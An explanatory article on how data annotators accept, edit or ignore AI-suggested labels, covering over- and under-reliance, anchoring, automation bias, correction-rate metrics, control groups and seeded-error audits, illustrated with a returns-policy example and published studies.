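# How data annotators use AI suggestions: accepting, editing and ignoring model output

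## What does it mean to rely on a suggested label?

Data labelling means attaching answers to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. The example might be a photograph, a table from a company report or a customer's question, and the answer might be a category, a marked passage, a number or a written reply. Annotators supply the answers. Some are crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform. Others are specialists, because a project on health care or employment law needs people who know the field.

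Developers use most of the finished labels for training, in which they adjust the model's numerical weights until its outputs come close to the annotators' answers. This is called fine-tuning if the model already handles language in general and the new examples only adapt it to one job. Developers hold back some labelled examples for testing and count how often the model's output matches the gold label, the answer they treat as correct. A wrong label in the training data trains the model towards a wrong answer, while a wrong label in the test data makes a right output count as a failure or a wrong one as a success. Test sets contain such errors. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) points to a public catalogue of label errors in common benchmarks and to severely inconsistent labels in MultiWOZ, a popular collection of dialogues.

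Labelling by hand is slow, so many projects now have a model suggest labels first. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that jobs which once took weeks can finish in days this way, and they mention driverless cars and misinformation detection among the uses. The annotator now mostly judges answers instead of producing them.

### Three forms of suggestion

In an invented example, an online shop wants a model that sorts customers' messages and replies to them. One customer writes, "The kettle came three weeks ago and the lid was cracked when I opened the box. Can I still send it back?" The annotator has the shop's returns policy open beside the message. It gives customers 14 days to return things they don't want and 60 days to return things that arrived damaged. The gold label is therefore "damaged goods", and the right reply is yes.

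The model might suggest a list of likely labels. Suppose the shop has 300 labels, too many for one screen, and the model puts five at the top, with "unwanted purchase" first and "damaged goods" third. The annotator clicks one of the five or types into a search box, and nothing enters the dataset until she does. Levy and colleagues (2021) observe in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* that many tools for tagging things named in a text assume at most 30 or 40 labels, few enough to show at once. Annotators with bigger label sets have had to search outside websites for the right label, so a short list can save them a good deal of work.

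A pre-annotation goes further by filling in the answer field in advance. When the annotator opens the message, "unwanted purchase" is already entered. If she presses "next", that label goes into the dataset, whether she agreed with it or never read it. If she disagrees, she has to search the 300 labels for a better one.

The third form is a drafted answer, which the annotator edits into a training example for the model that will write replies. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, describe the older way to collect such replies, in which two annotators play customer and agent with a reference document in front of them. A cheaper arrangement uses one annotator, who asks the customer's questions and corrects what a language model drafts for the agent. For the kettle, the draft might read, "I'm sorry to hear that.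 Our returns window is 14 days, so we can't take it back." The draft is polite and on topic, and its figure comes from the policy, but the answer is wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues were particularly interested in drafts like this, which are relevant to the question but unsupported by the document, because people find them hard to spot.

### Using a suggestion and rejecting it

For any of these forms, a researcher can sort cases into a two-by-two table by whether the suggestion was right and whether the annotator used it.

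| | Annotator uses it | Annotator rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Suggestion is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is using a wrong suggestion, as when the annotator keeps the incorrect label "unwanted purchase". Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion, as when the model correctly suggests "damaged goods" and the annotator changes it to "late delivery". Appropriate reliance is either using a correct suggestion or rejecting or ignoring a wrong one.

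Reliance here means behavior, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes from trust, an attitude. An annotator with a daily quota may think poorly of the model and accept its labels anyway. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 10 graded people with some version of the table above. Most of the others also took into account what the person would have answered alone, since someone who had already settled on "damaged goods" before seeing the same suggestion hasn't relied on it in any meaningful sense.

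The table classifies how people treat suggestions, so someone can rely on them appropriately and still produce wrong labels. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example in which Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. They then get suggestions from a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let both of them tell exactly when it is right. Each accepts the right suggestions and works out the rest unaided. Avery ends up with 82% correct labels (the model's 10%, plus 80% of the other 90%) and Blake with 55%. Both have perfect appropriate reliance. When Blake replaces a wrong suggestion with another wrong class, that still falls in an "appropriate" cell.

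Partial use is harder to classify, and it is common with drafted answers. The annotator might correct "14 days" to "60 days" but overlook the second half of the sentence, so that the shop refuses a return its stated deadline allows. It is unclear whether she has used the suggestion or rejected it. She might also keep the whole draft and add the correct rule below it. Ashktorab and colleagues saw people do this, which produced contradictory replies.

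She can also use the model's idea without its words. Suppose she deletes the draft and types, "I'm afraid you are a week too late." She wrote every word, but the 14-day limit came from the model. Ashktorab and colleagues logged each press of a copy button but found the log a poor guide to reliance because it missed cases like this, so they had to read the replies and judge.

When the model suggests a list of five labels, an annotator may search past them, find "damaged goods" herself further down, and never notice that it was the third suggestion. The kettle message arguably also needs the label "question about a deadline", which the model did not suggest. If she doesn't add it either, the missed label doesn't fit in any cell, because there was no suggestion to accept or reject.

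For these reasons, some studies compare groups of annotators instead of trying to classify single choices. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) defines suggestion bias as a pattern in which people who see suggestions tend to accept them and decide differently from people who see none. Comparison with a control group that labels the same items without suggestions can reveal an influence that click logs would not record.

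### Anchoring, automation bias and reasonable trust

Anchoring is the pull of a first value on the judgement that follows it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described people who start from whatever value is at hand and adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the wheel obviously gave no information about the United Nations.

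Suppose the shop also wants each customer's anger rated from 0 to 10. An annotator who would have written 2 sees a suggested 8 and settles on 5. In a table of accepted and rejected suggestions, this would be recorded as a rejection, although she moved halfway towards the suggestion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure of such shifts called the weight of advice. Categories have no scale, so a suggested category presumably influences her by changing what she considers first: with "unwanted purchase" on the screen, she reads the message looking for signs of one.

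Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring advice, quotes in full an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which is more useful here because it identifies what goes wrong. The automated cue replaces the person's own search for information, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is accepting a wrong recommendation, as with "unwanted purchase". An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the missing "question about a deadline".

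Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is a strong claim from before the time of language models, and only experiments with annotators can settle how far it applies to labelling.

Automation bias differs from anchoring in how much the annotator checks. An annotator who rereads the message carefully but still gives a score too close to the suggested 8 is anchored, and would be even if the number had come from a colleague or the spin of a wheel. One who never opens the returns policy because the model has already given an answer shows automation bias. Either may end up in the over-reliance cell, and a researcher can't tell from the cell alone which bias was involved.

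Accepting a wrong suggestion can be a sensible decision. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which a person has historically been right 60% of the time and the model 99.999%. If she is unsure, it makes sense to go with the model, yet on the rare item where the model is wrong, judging by the outcome would count her choice as over-reliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded kind, in which relying on the model is appropriate whenever one should expect it to do better than the person. That expectation can depend on the type of item. A camera's automatic exposure is usually right but goes wrong on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, an annotator who has learned that the model rarely errs on "late delivery" might accept every such label and read each "unwanted purchase" closely. She will miss some wrong labels, but it would be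 odd to call that a bias.

In labelling, though, this defence has limits. Fok and Weld point out that someone who defers to the model solely because of its past record cannot do better than the model. If an annotator accepts every suggestion, the finished dataset is just the model's output, and the shop has paid for a review that changed nothing. The shop needs her to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which is different from following the model at the right rate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the two. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 messages, and two annotators each accept 90 of its labels. The careful one accepts the 90 right labels and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The careless one accepts labels without reading the messages, so on average she lets in 9 of the 10 wrong labels and rejects 9 right ones.

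### Shared errors and scattered errors

Annotators make mistakes even without a model's help, so whether mistakes that start with a model deserve special worry depends on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes the labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which distorts them the same way each time. Projects usually check for errors by having two or more annotators label the same items independently and comparing the results, often with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. These checks work well against random error.

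A made-up example shows how shared suggestions can weaken that safeguard. Three annotators decide whether each of 1,000 messages concerns damaged goods, and the project keeps the majority answer. Working alone, each mislabels 100 messages at random. The majority answer is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same message, which happens on about 28 messages. Now suppose all three get the same pre-annotations, 100 of them wrong, and each annotator corrects a random 30 of those and never changes a correct label. Each now makes 70 errors instead of 100, but at least two of them miss the same error on about 78 messages, so the final labels contain nearly three times as many errors as before. Agreement between any two annotators still rises from 82% to about 96%.

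Real annotators don't behave this neatly. Even without suggestions they share some errors, because a confusing message confuses everybody. The outcome also depends on how many suggestions are wrong and how many of those the annotators catch. If each annotator caught about two thirds of the wrong suggestions, the vote would do as well as it did without the model. If only 20 suggestions were wrong to begin with, it could hardly do worse. The rise in agreement is misleading. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement, which can overstate it when everyone saw the same suggestions. They also cite earlier work in which errors after pre-annotation were more systematic than those people made without it.

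Agreement can rise without quality falling. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked the grammatical structure of sentences with and without pre-annotations from a highly accurate parser (a program that analyses syntax). The pre-annotations made the work faster and more consistent without lowering its quality.

Shared errors that get through form a pattern that a new model can learn in training. If annotators make random mistakes on messages about late-reported damage, most of those messages still carry the right label, and the new model can learn it despite the noise. But if one model's incorrect "unwanted purchase" label survives on nearly all of them, the new model learns that label instead. Beck and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will go on to shape later human decisions. At the shop, the new model would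 suggest labels for the next batch of messages. A test set labelled in the same way would not expose the fault, because a model that repeated the error would match the gold labels, while a model that applied the 60-day rule correctly would be marked wrong.

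## How is good reliance told apart from blind acceptance?

A labelling tool can easily log how often an annotator leaves suggestions unchanged, and researchers often report similar figures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 reported how often people agreed with the model, and 8 reported how often they changed a first answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right, so a manager at the online shop can't use them to tell a careful annotator from a careless one. Someone has to compare the suggestions with gold labels to do that.

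### From correction rates to errors in the data

Beck and colleagues had people check emissions figures taken from company reports, then scored each person on three measures based on this comparison. In the formulas below, "flagging" a suggestion means marking it as wrong.

Accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions flagged) ÷ all suggestions

Undercorrection rate, u = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

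Overcorrection rate, o = right suggestions flagged ÷ all right suggestions

The two correction rates are more informative than accuracy because they have different denominators. If the model is right on 90% of messages, an annotator who accepts every suggestion unread has a respectable-looking accuracy of 90%, but her undercorrection rate is 100% because she also accepts every wrong suggestion.

All three measures assess her verdicts on the suggestions, but the shop cares about the final labels. She can correctly flag an error and still replace it with another wrong label, so the final error rate also depends on r, the share of flagged errors that she replaces with the right label. On a yes-or-no question, r is always 1 because only the right answer is left. With 300 labels to choose from, r can be much lower.

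Let p be the share of suggestions that are right. Wrong suggestions then make up 1 − p of the items. The annotator leaves a share u of them standing, and of the remaining 1 − u she gives a share 1 − r some other wrong label. Right suggestions make up p of the items, and she spoils a share o of them. (This assumes that each item has exactly one right label, so that any change to a right suggestion is an error.) Adding up the three sources of error gives the final error rate, E:

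E = (1 − p)[u + (1 − u)(1 − r)] + p·o

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each review 1,000 messages. The model is right on 900 of them (p = 0.9), and both annotators repair 90% of the errors they flag (r = 0.9). A has an undercorrection rate of 40% and an overcorrection rate of 3%. B's rates are 60% and about 5.2% (47/900).

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40 | 60 |
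| Wrong suggestions flagged but badly repaired | 6 | 4 |
| Right suggestions changed to a wrong label | 27 | 47 |
| **Wrong labels at the end** | **73 (7.3%)** | **111 (11.1%)** |
| Suggestions accepted, right or wrong | 913 (91.3%) | 913 (91.3%) |

A and B have identical acceptance rates, but B ends up with 50% more errors. B also makes more errors than the 100 the model would have made unchecked. An acceptance rate of 91.3% could leave anywhere from about 22 errors, if all 87 rejected suggestions were wrong, to 187, if all 87 were right.

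The formula also shows when a review is worth having at all. The final error rate is lower than the model's own only if

(1 − p)(1 − u)r > p·o

The left side is the share of items on which the annotator changes a wrong label to a right one, and the right side is the share on which she changes a right label to a wrong one. A corrects 54 labels and introduces 27 errors, while B corrects 36 and introduces 47.

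A better model makes this condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer wrong suggestions to repair and more right ones to spoil. If annotator A worked with a model that is right 99% of the time, and her rates stayed the same, she would repair about 5 labels per 1,000 and spoil about 30. Her review would raise the error rate from 1% to 3.4%. A real annotator would probably change fewer labels once she noticed how good the model was, but she would still have to spoil fewer than about one right suggestion in 180 to reduce errors.

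### When accuracy goes up for the wrong reason

The manager needs to track the correction rates as well as the final error rate, because B could lower her error rate from 11.1% to 10% by no longer reading the messages and accepting every suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a change to the interface can raise accuracy merely because it makes people follow the model more often.

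In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a model's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

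*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a way to put a size on each fault. It compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the model's and always picks the one more likely to be right. It then restricts this ideal decision-maker to following the model exactly as often as the real person did, though still on the best-chosen occasions. Whatever performance the restriction costs is reliance loss, the price of following the model too often or too seldom. The real person usually does worse still, and the rest of the gap is discrimination loss, the price of following it on the wrong items. (The framework counts only items on which the person and the model disagree, since on the others there is no way to say whom she followed.)

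The paper applies this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the model too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the model's answer on. The ideal was generous because the calculation effectively let it learn from the experiment's own results, but a stricter version led to the same conclusions. If labelling is similar, telling annotators to trust the model less would achieve little. A and B, for example, already follow the model equally often, and B's problem is that she chooses the wrong labels to reject.

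### Asking for the annotator's own answer first

Correction rates are also flawed because they count an accepted label as reliance even if the annotator had already chosen it herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer before they see the advice, then keep or revise their answer. Their two ratios ignore every item on which the first answer and the advice agreed.

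Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which she dropped a wrong answer for right advice ÷ all cases in which her answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which she kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which her answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 messages alone and gets 800 right, while the model gets 900 right. Both are right on 770 messages, only the model on 130, only the annotator on 30, and neither on 70. After seeing the model's suggestions, she switches to its label on 91 of the 130 messages where only the model was right, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. She keeps her own label on 18 of the 30 where only she was right, so her relative self-reliance is 60%.

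The annotator accepted 861 of the 900 correct suggestions, or 96%, but she had already written the same label for 770 of them. On the other 130, where she needed the model's help, she accepted 91, or 70%. A plain table of accepted and rejected suggestions would have shown only the 96%, which overstates how well she used the model's help.

If nothing else changes, she ends with 879 right labels, more than she got alone but fewer than the model got. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the model together beat both the person alone and the model alone. To beat the model, she would have to keep a right answer against wrong advice (18 times here) more often than she refuses a right suggestion (39 times). The condition for a worthwhile review likewise compares labels saved with labels spoiled.

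Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The researchers chose 16 reviews so that half of the advice would be wrong. People who saw only the advice had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, so they mostly stuck to their first answers whether or not these were right, even though only 55% of those answers were correct. A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, and their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69%.

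The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more willing to switch to right advice but less able to resist wrong advice. Reporting only the first ratio would have made the examples look like a success.

But requiring people to answer before they see the advice changes the task being measured, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. A person who has already worked through a review is mentally prepared for the advice and may therefore over-rely on it less. She may also anchor on her own first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues think could explain why their participants so rarely took correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no separate human answer, and they study decisions where the advice arrives together with the task.

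This objection seems especially strong for labelling. Someone who has just typed "damaged goods" has had to think about the message, while someone who accepts a pre-annotation may not have read the message at all. Annotators who show a relative self-reliance of 60% in an answer-first study could easily do much worse in the shop's real interface.

It isn't clear how large the distortion is. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the recommendation and people who saw it straight away. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analyses their data and gives reasons to doubt that the two conditions were so alike. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design with two or more steps, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance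 concerns people who had already committed to an answer.

A sensible compromise is to use the ratios to find out whether annotators can tell good suggestions from bad ones once they have thought about the item, and to use correction rates, measured in their normal interface, to find out whether they do so in their daily work. Projects should expect to need many items to calculate the ratios. In the example above, only 30 of the 1,000 messages counted towards relative self-reliance.

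### Comparing with annotators who see no suggestions

The other way to find out what people would have answered is to ask a control group of different people, who work under the same conditions but see no suggestions. Random assignment matters because if the most experienced annotators volunteer to work unaided, the comparison will mix up the effect of the suggestions with the effect of experience.

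In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, a group of annotators who all perform like annotator A would accept 40 of the 100 wrong suggestions. Some of those 40 errors might have happened without the model, because some of the messages are confusing and people might have chosen the same wrong label unprompted. If the control group gives 15 of the 100 messages exactly the label that the model would have suggested, then the suggestions account for only about 25 of the 40 errors.

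The control group also shows what errors the suggestions prevented. Suppose this group puts some other wrong label on a further 10 of those messages and mislabels 108 of the 900 that the model labeled correctly.

| Wrong labels | With suggestions | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages with wrong suggestions | 46 | 25 |
| 900 messages with right suggestions | 27 | 108 |
| All 1,000 messages | 73 | 133 |

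So the suggestions added 21 errors on the messages where the model was wrong and prevented 81 on the rest. Whether this is a good result for the shop depends on which errors matter most to it. Annotator B made 111 errors, which is more than the model would have made alone but fewer than people make unaided. If the shop's real alternative to suggestions is labelling by hand, then B's reliance on them, though poor, still leaves it better off.

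An annotator can't label the same message both with and without the suggestion unless she answers before seeing it, and that order changes the task. An easier option is to hide the suggestion on a random tenth of everyone's messages. The same people then work under both conditions, but those who have picked up the model's habits may apply them even without suggestions, which would make the measured influence too small. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on labels that people gave without advice, then using it to predict what an assisted person would have answered before seeing the advice. Someone still has to collect the unaided labels, and the prediction is only an approximation.

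A control group shows only the average effect of a suggestion. It can show that the suggestion caused about 25 of the 40 wrong labels, but not which 25. It can also hide effects that cancel out, as when a suggestion persuades some annotators and irritates others into picking something else. However, it doesn't require guessing what annotators were thinking, and when a task has no single right label, researchers can compare aided answers with the spread of unaided answers instead of with a gold label.

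### Clicks, seconds and judged use

Because control groups cost money, researchers also look for signs of reliance in what each annotator did. The tool can record how long she spent on an item, whether she searched the label list or opened the returns policy, and whether she pressed the button that copies a draft.

Time spent on each item is the easiest trace to collect, but it can be uninformative. In Beck and colleagues' data, people spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 on screens with right ones. They also spent the same time on average whether they judged the suggestion correctly or not. Slower annotators were somewhat more accurate overall in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other traits, but time didn't identify the items on which someone went wrong. Extremely short times are better evidence than long ones, because nobody can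 read a 200-word complaint in two seconds, while a long time may mean careful thought, confusion or an interruption.

Searches are a closer measure of checking, because an annotator who opens the policy is at least looking for information that didn't come from the model. Still, she may read the wrong paragraph. A colleague who knows the 60-day rule by heart may never open the policy, and would look careless in the log despite being the better annotator.

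For drafted answers, copy clicks don't capture paraphrasing, so Ashktorab and colleagues also used readers' judgement. Four authors divided up the submitted replies and read each one alongside the model's draft, the reference document and a gold answer, without knowing which version of the interface the writer had used. They recorded whether the writer appeared to have used the model's response, and could answer "I don't know" and leave the case for the team to resolve later. Another author then checked all the ratings for consistency.

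This method also has weaknesses. Raters answered only yes or no, so a reply that borrowed one phrase counted the same as one copied whole. Correct drafts pose another problem. If the policy says that customers have 60 days to return damaged goods, a correct draft and a correct reply written independently will both say "60 days", perhaps in nearly the same words, and a rater may wrongly conclude that the reply relied on the draft. Reliance is easier to detect when the draft is wrong, because a figure in the reply that matches the draft but appears nowhere in the policy probably came from the draft.

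A project could estimate how often raters wrongly judge that a writer used the model's text by mixing in replies from people who never saw a draft. If raters judge that 20% of those people used it, then a rate of 50% among assisted writers considerably overstates actual use. Raters' judgments of use therefore work best with a small control group.

### Seeded errors in a live project

Experimenters know which suggestions are wrong, usually because they chose them, but in a live project nobody does. The project manager could ask experts to label a random sample of finished items, which works well if she only wants the final error rate. If that rate is near 7%, a sample of about 626 items estimates it to within 2 percentage points. The experts must not see the suggestions or the annotators' labels, since their own labels could then contain the errors that the audit is supposed to find.

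Such a sample gives a much less precise estimate of the undercorrection rate, which depends only on items with wrong suggestions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, about 63 of the 626 items will have wrong suggestions. For an undercorrection rate near 30%, the margin of error is then about 11 percentage points either way.

The manager can work around the shortage with seeded errors. She takes messages that already have gold labels from experts, attaches wrong suggestions, and mixes them unmarked into the ordinary work. The share of these suggestions that annotators leave unchanged estimates u. The labels they enter for the seeded errors they flag are used to estimate r. To estimate o as well, she has to mix in gold-labelled messages with right suggestions. Before anyone trains on the data, she replaces the annotators' labels for all these messages with the gold labels.

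The standard formula for the number of seeded errors is

n = 1.96² × u(1 − u) ÷ d²

where d is the margin of error she will tolerate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For u near 0.3 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or about 323 wrong suggestions.

The formula assumes that each seeded error provides independent information. But one annotator may miss most of hers and another almost none, so 20 results from the same person provide less information than 20 results from different people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect. Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with an estimated design effect of 1.25, based on earlier labels that non-experts had given to the same kind of tables. At that value, the shop would need about 404 seeded errors. A project with only a few annotators who each see many seeded errors could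 need considerably more.

Without seeding, the manager would have to rely on the model's own mistakes. At a natural error rate of 10%, finding 323 mistakes takes about 3,230 reviewed messages, and finding 404 for the larger sample takes about 4,040. Experts would have to label every one of those messages to find the wrong suggestions. With seeding, they need to label only the 323 or 404 seeded messages.

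These numbers are for a whole project. An annotator who missed 6 of 20 seeded errors has an estimated undercorrection rate of 30%, give or take 20 points, which is far too imprecise for ranking annotators or deciding who gets a bonus.

It is also easy to spend the whole budget measuring undercorrection and neglect overcorrection. In the shop's case, a 1-point error in the overcorrection rate o shifts the estimated final error rate by 0.9 points, while a 5-point error in the undercorrection rate u shifts it by only 0.45 points, because wrong suggestions are rare. Estimating an overcorrection rate near 3% to within 1 point takes about 1,118 right suggestions with gold labels.

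### What seeding teaches annotators

Seeded errors make the model look worse than it is. If the manager hides 323 of them among 10,000 messages, the share of wrong suggestions that annotators see rises from 10% to about 13%, which they may not notice. If she puts them all in a batch of 1,000, it rises to 39%. Annotators might then become warier, catching more errors but also changing more right labels to wrong ones. The measured undercorrection rate would then be lower than the rate in ordinary weeks. Laboratory results may have the same problem, because experimenters tend to use many wrong suggestions in order to have enough to count. Half of the drafts in Ashktorab and colleagues' study were wrong by design, as was half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues'.

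The evidence on how quickly people adjust is mixed. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Ten tables in one sitting may be too few to learn from. Schoeffer and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to over-rely on a highly skilled system and under-rely on a less skilled one. An annotator who overlooks an error also learns nothing from it unless someone tells her, so seeding errors without feedback might improve only the annotators who are already careful.

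Telling annotators which seeds they missed would reach the careless ones, but it would also make the test a form of training. The project may need that training, but annotators could learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose the manager makes all her seeds by replacing "damaged goods" with "late delivery", because such swaps are easy to produce. Attentive annotators will learn to suspect "late delivery" and check it closely. If the model's real weakness is "unwanted purchase", they will have shifted their effort to the wrong place, even as their results on the seeds keep improving.

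The best seeds are therefore the model's own mistakes. Experts can collect these from an earlier batch, and the manager can reinsert them a few at a time, in roughly the proportions in which the model makes them. At one seed per hundred messages, the share of wrong suggestions rises only from 10% to 10.9%, but placing 323 seeds then takes 32,300 messages. Experts can also audit a small sample of ordinary messages. If annotators catch 70% of the seeded errors but only half of the natural ones, they have probably learned to recognise the seeds, or the seeds were too easy.

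## Do annotators catch wrong labels and missing ones?

In tasks with a checkable answer, annotators usually catch most of the wrong labels a model suggests. They are worse at adding labels the model left out. For the kettle message, they would be more likely to correct "unwanted purchase" than to add the missing "question about a deadline".

### Tagging every word

In part-of-speech tagging, every word gets a tag such as "noun" or "past participle", so no label can go missing. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two people tagged sentences from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus whose existing tags served as gold labels. Both first tagged 50 sentences from scratch, then later went over the same sentences with pre-annotations. Half of the pre-annotations came from a good tagger (96.4% of words correct) and half from a poor one (81.6%).

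| Share of words tagged correctly | Good tagger's half: alone | With pre-annotation | Poor tagger's half: alone | With pre-annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The weaker annotator did better with either tagger than alone, even though one tagger was wrong far more often than this annotator working alone. The stronger annotator scored 2.3 points lower with the poor tagger. Fort and Sagot blame lapses in concentration, because the mistakes left in the text were too obvious to explain otherwise. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working without pre-annotations.

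These figures limit how many wrong tags could have got through. The poor tagger's half contains 523 words, so at the tagger's average accuracy about 96 tags would have been wrong. The stronger annotator finished that half with about 22 errors of all kinds, so they must have caught at least three quarters of the wrong tags. In the good tagger's half, about 18 tags would have been wrong and the same annotator finished with 9 errors, so we can be sure only that they caught at least half.

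With two annotators and 50 sentences, a change of 2.3 points amounts to a dozen words. Both annotators had also seen the sentences before, so practice or memory may account for some of the weaker annotator's gains. The stronger annotator's mistakes were scattered without pre-annotations, but with the good tagger's pre-annotations they clustered on tagging past participles as adjectives, a mistake the tagger also tended to make.

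Pre-annotation saved a lot of time. The two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten sentences from scratch, but each took about 2.5 minutes with the good tagger. Working with the poor tagger was not significantly slower. Only the worst of the eight taggers in the study, at 66.5% accuracy, clearly slowed people down. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time however good the tags are, and that correcting them adds little time until there are many errors. A project manager who tracks only speed could therefore fail to notice that one tagger lowers the best annotator's accuracy while another does not. However, Greinacher and Horn (2018), in *The DALPHI annotation framework*, gave 66 beginners simulated pre-annotations for German news articles and found that those that were right only 10% of the time gave no significant help.

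### Harder texts and longer sessions

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) chose a task on which even experts often disagree, unlike tagging, which is easy enough for people to agree almost perfectly. University students had written short accounts of how they diagnosed a fictional patient or worked out why a fictional pupil misbehaved. Five experts annotated the medical texts and four annotated the teaching texts. They marked each passage that showed a step of reasoning and classified it, for example as "hypothesis generation" or "evidence evaluation". Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts saw suggestions from a neural network. The other two experts in each field worked without suggestions, as a control group.

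The experts accepted 56% of the suggestions in medicine and 54% in teaching. In many of the rejections, they kept the suggested label and changed only where the passage began or ended, so a simple acceptance rate would understate how much they used the suggestions.

Schulz and colleagues looked for bias by comparing how closely experts who were shown suggestions and a control group agreed with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two groups agreed with the model about equally before anyone saw suggestions. Once the first group saw them, its agreement was about 0.1 higher than the control group's. In later texts without suggestions, the gap nearly vanished in teaching, but a smaller gap remained in medicine, as if the experts there had learned to label somewhat like the model.

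Schulz and colleagues call this bias negligible because an expert with suggestions and one without agreed about as well as two experts without, and the groups used the four categories in nearly the same proportions. This is good evidence against a large distortion, but it doesn't give an undercorrection rate. Experts with suggestions may have agreed more with the model because they accepted its errors or because they accepted right answers they would otherwise have missed. It's hard to tell which from the gold labels, because the project made them by majority vote and discussion among the same experts, and in medicine three of the five had seen the suggestions.

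Another worry is that annotators may start out careful but come to trust the model as they work. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* tested this with 21 students who had read the guidelines but had no other training. They sorted German tweets by whether each supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or was unrelated to them. Seven students worked unaided. Seven saw suggestions from a language model trained partly on experts' labels for 200 tweets. The other seven started with the same model, but it continued to learn from each student's own labels during the second round.

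The students accepted about the same share of suggestions in the first and second rounds of 100 tweets. Acceptance went from 73% to 72% in the group with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% in the group with the adapting one. The students also made sensible corrections. The model tended to label any tweet that mentioned "measures" as a comment on policy, including one about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip, and the fixed-model group changed 99 such labels to "unrelated".

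A stable acceptance rate is only weak evidence that annotators stay careful. The accuracy figures in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* are also limited evidence, because they come from 60 control tweets, drawn from the experts' original 200, on which few suggestions were wrong. Students averaged 91% accuracy with the fixed model and 83% with the adapting one, against 71% for unaided students. The suggestions themselves were right 97% and 94% of the time, so each student who received them saw only about two to four wrong ones. Accepting every suggestion unread would have beaten both groups' averages, so the students must have rejected a fair number of right labels.

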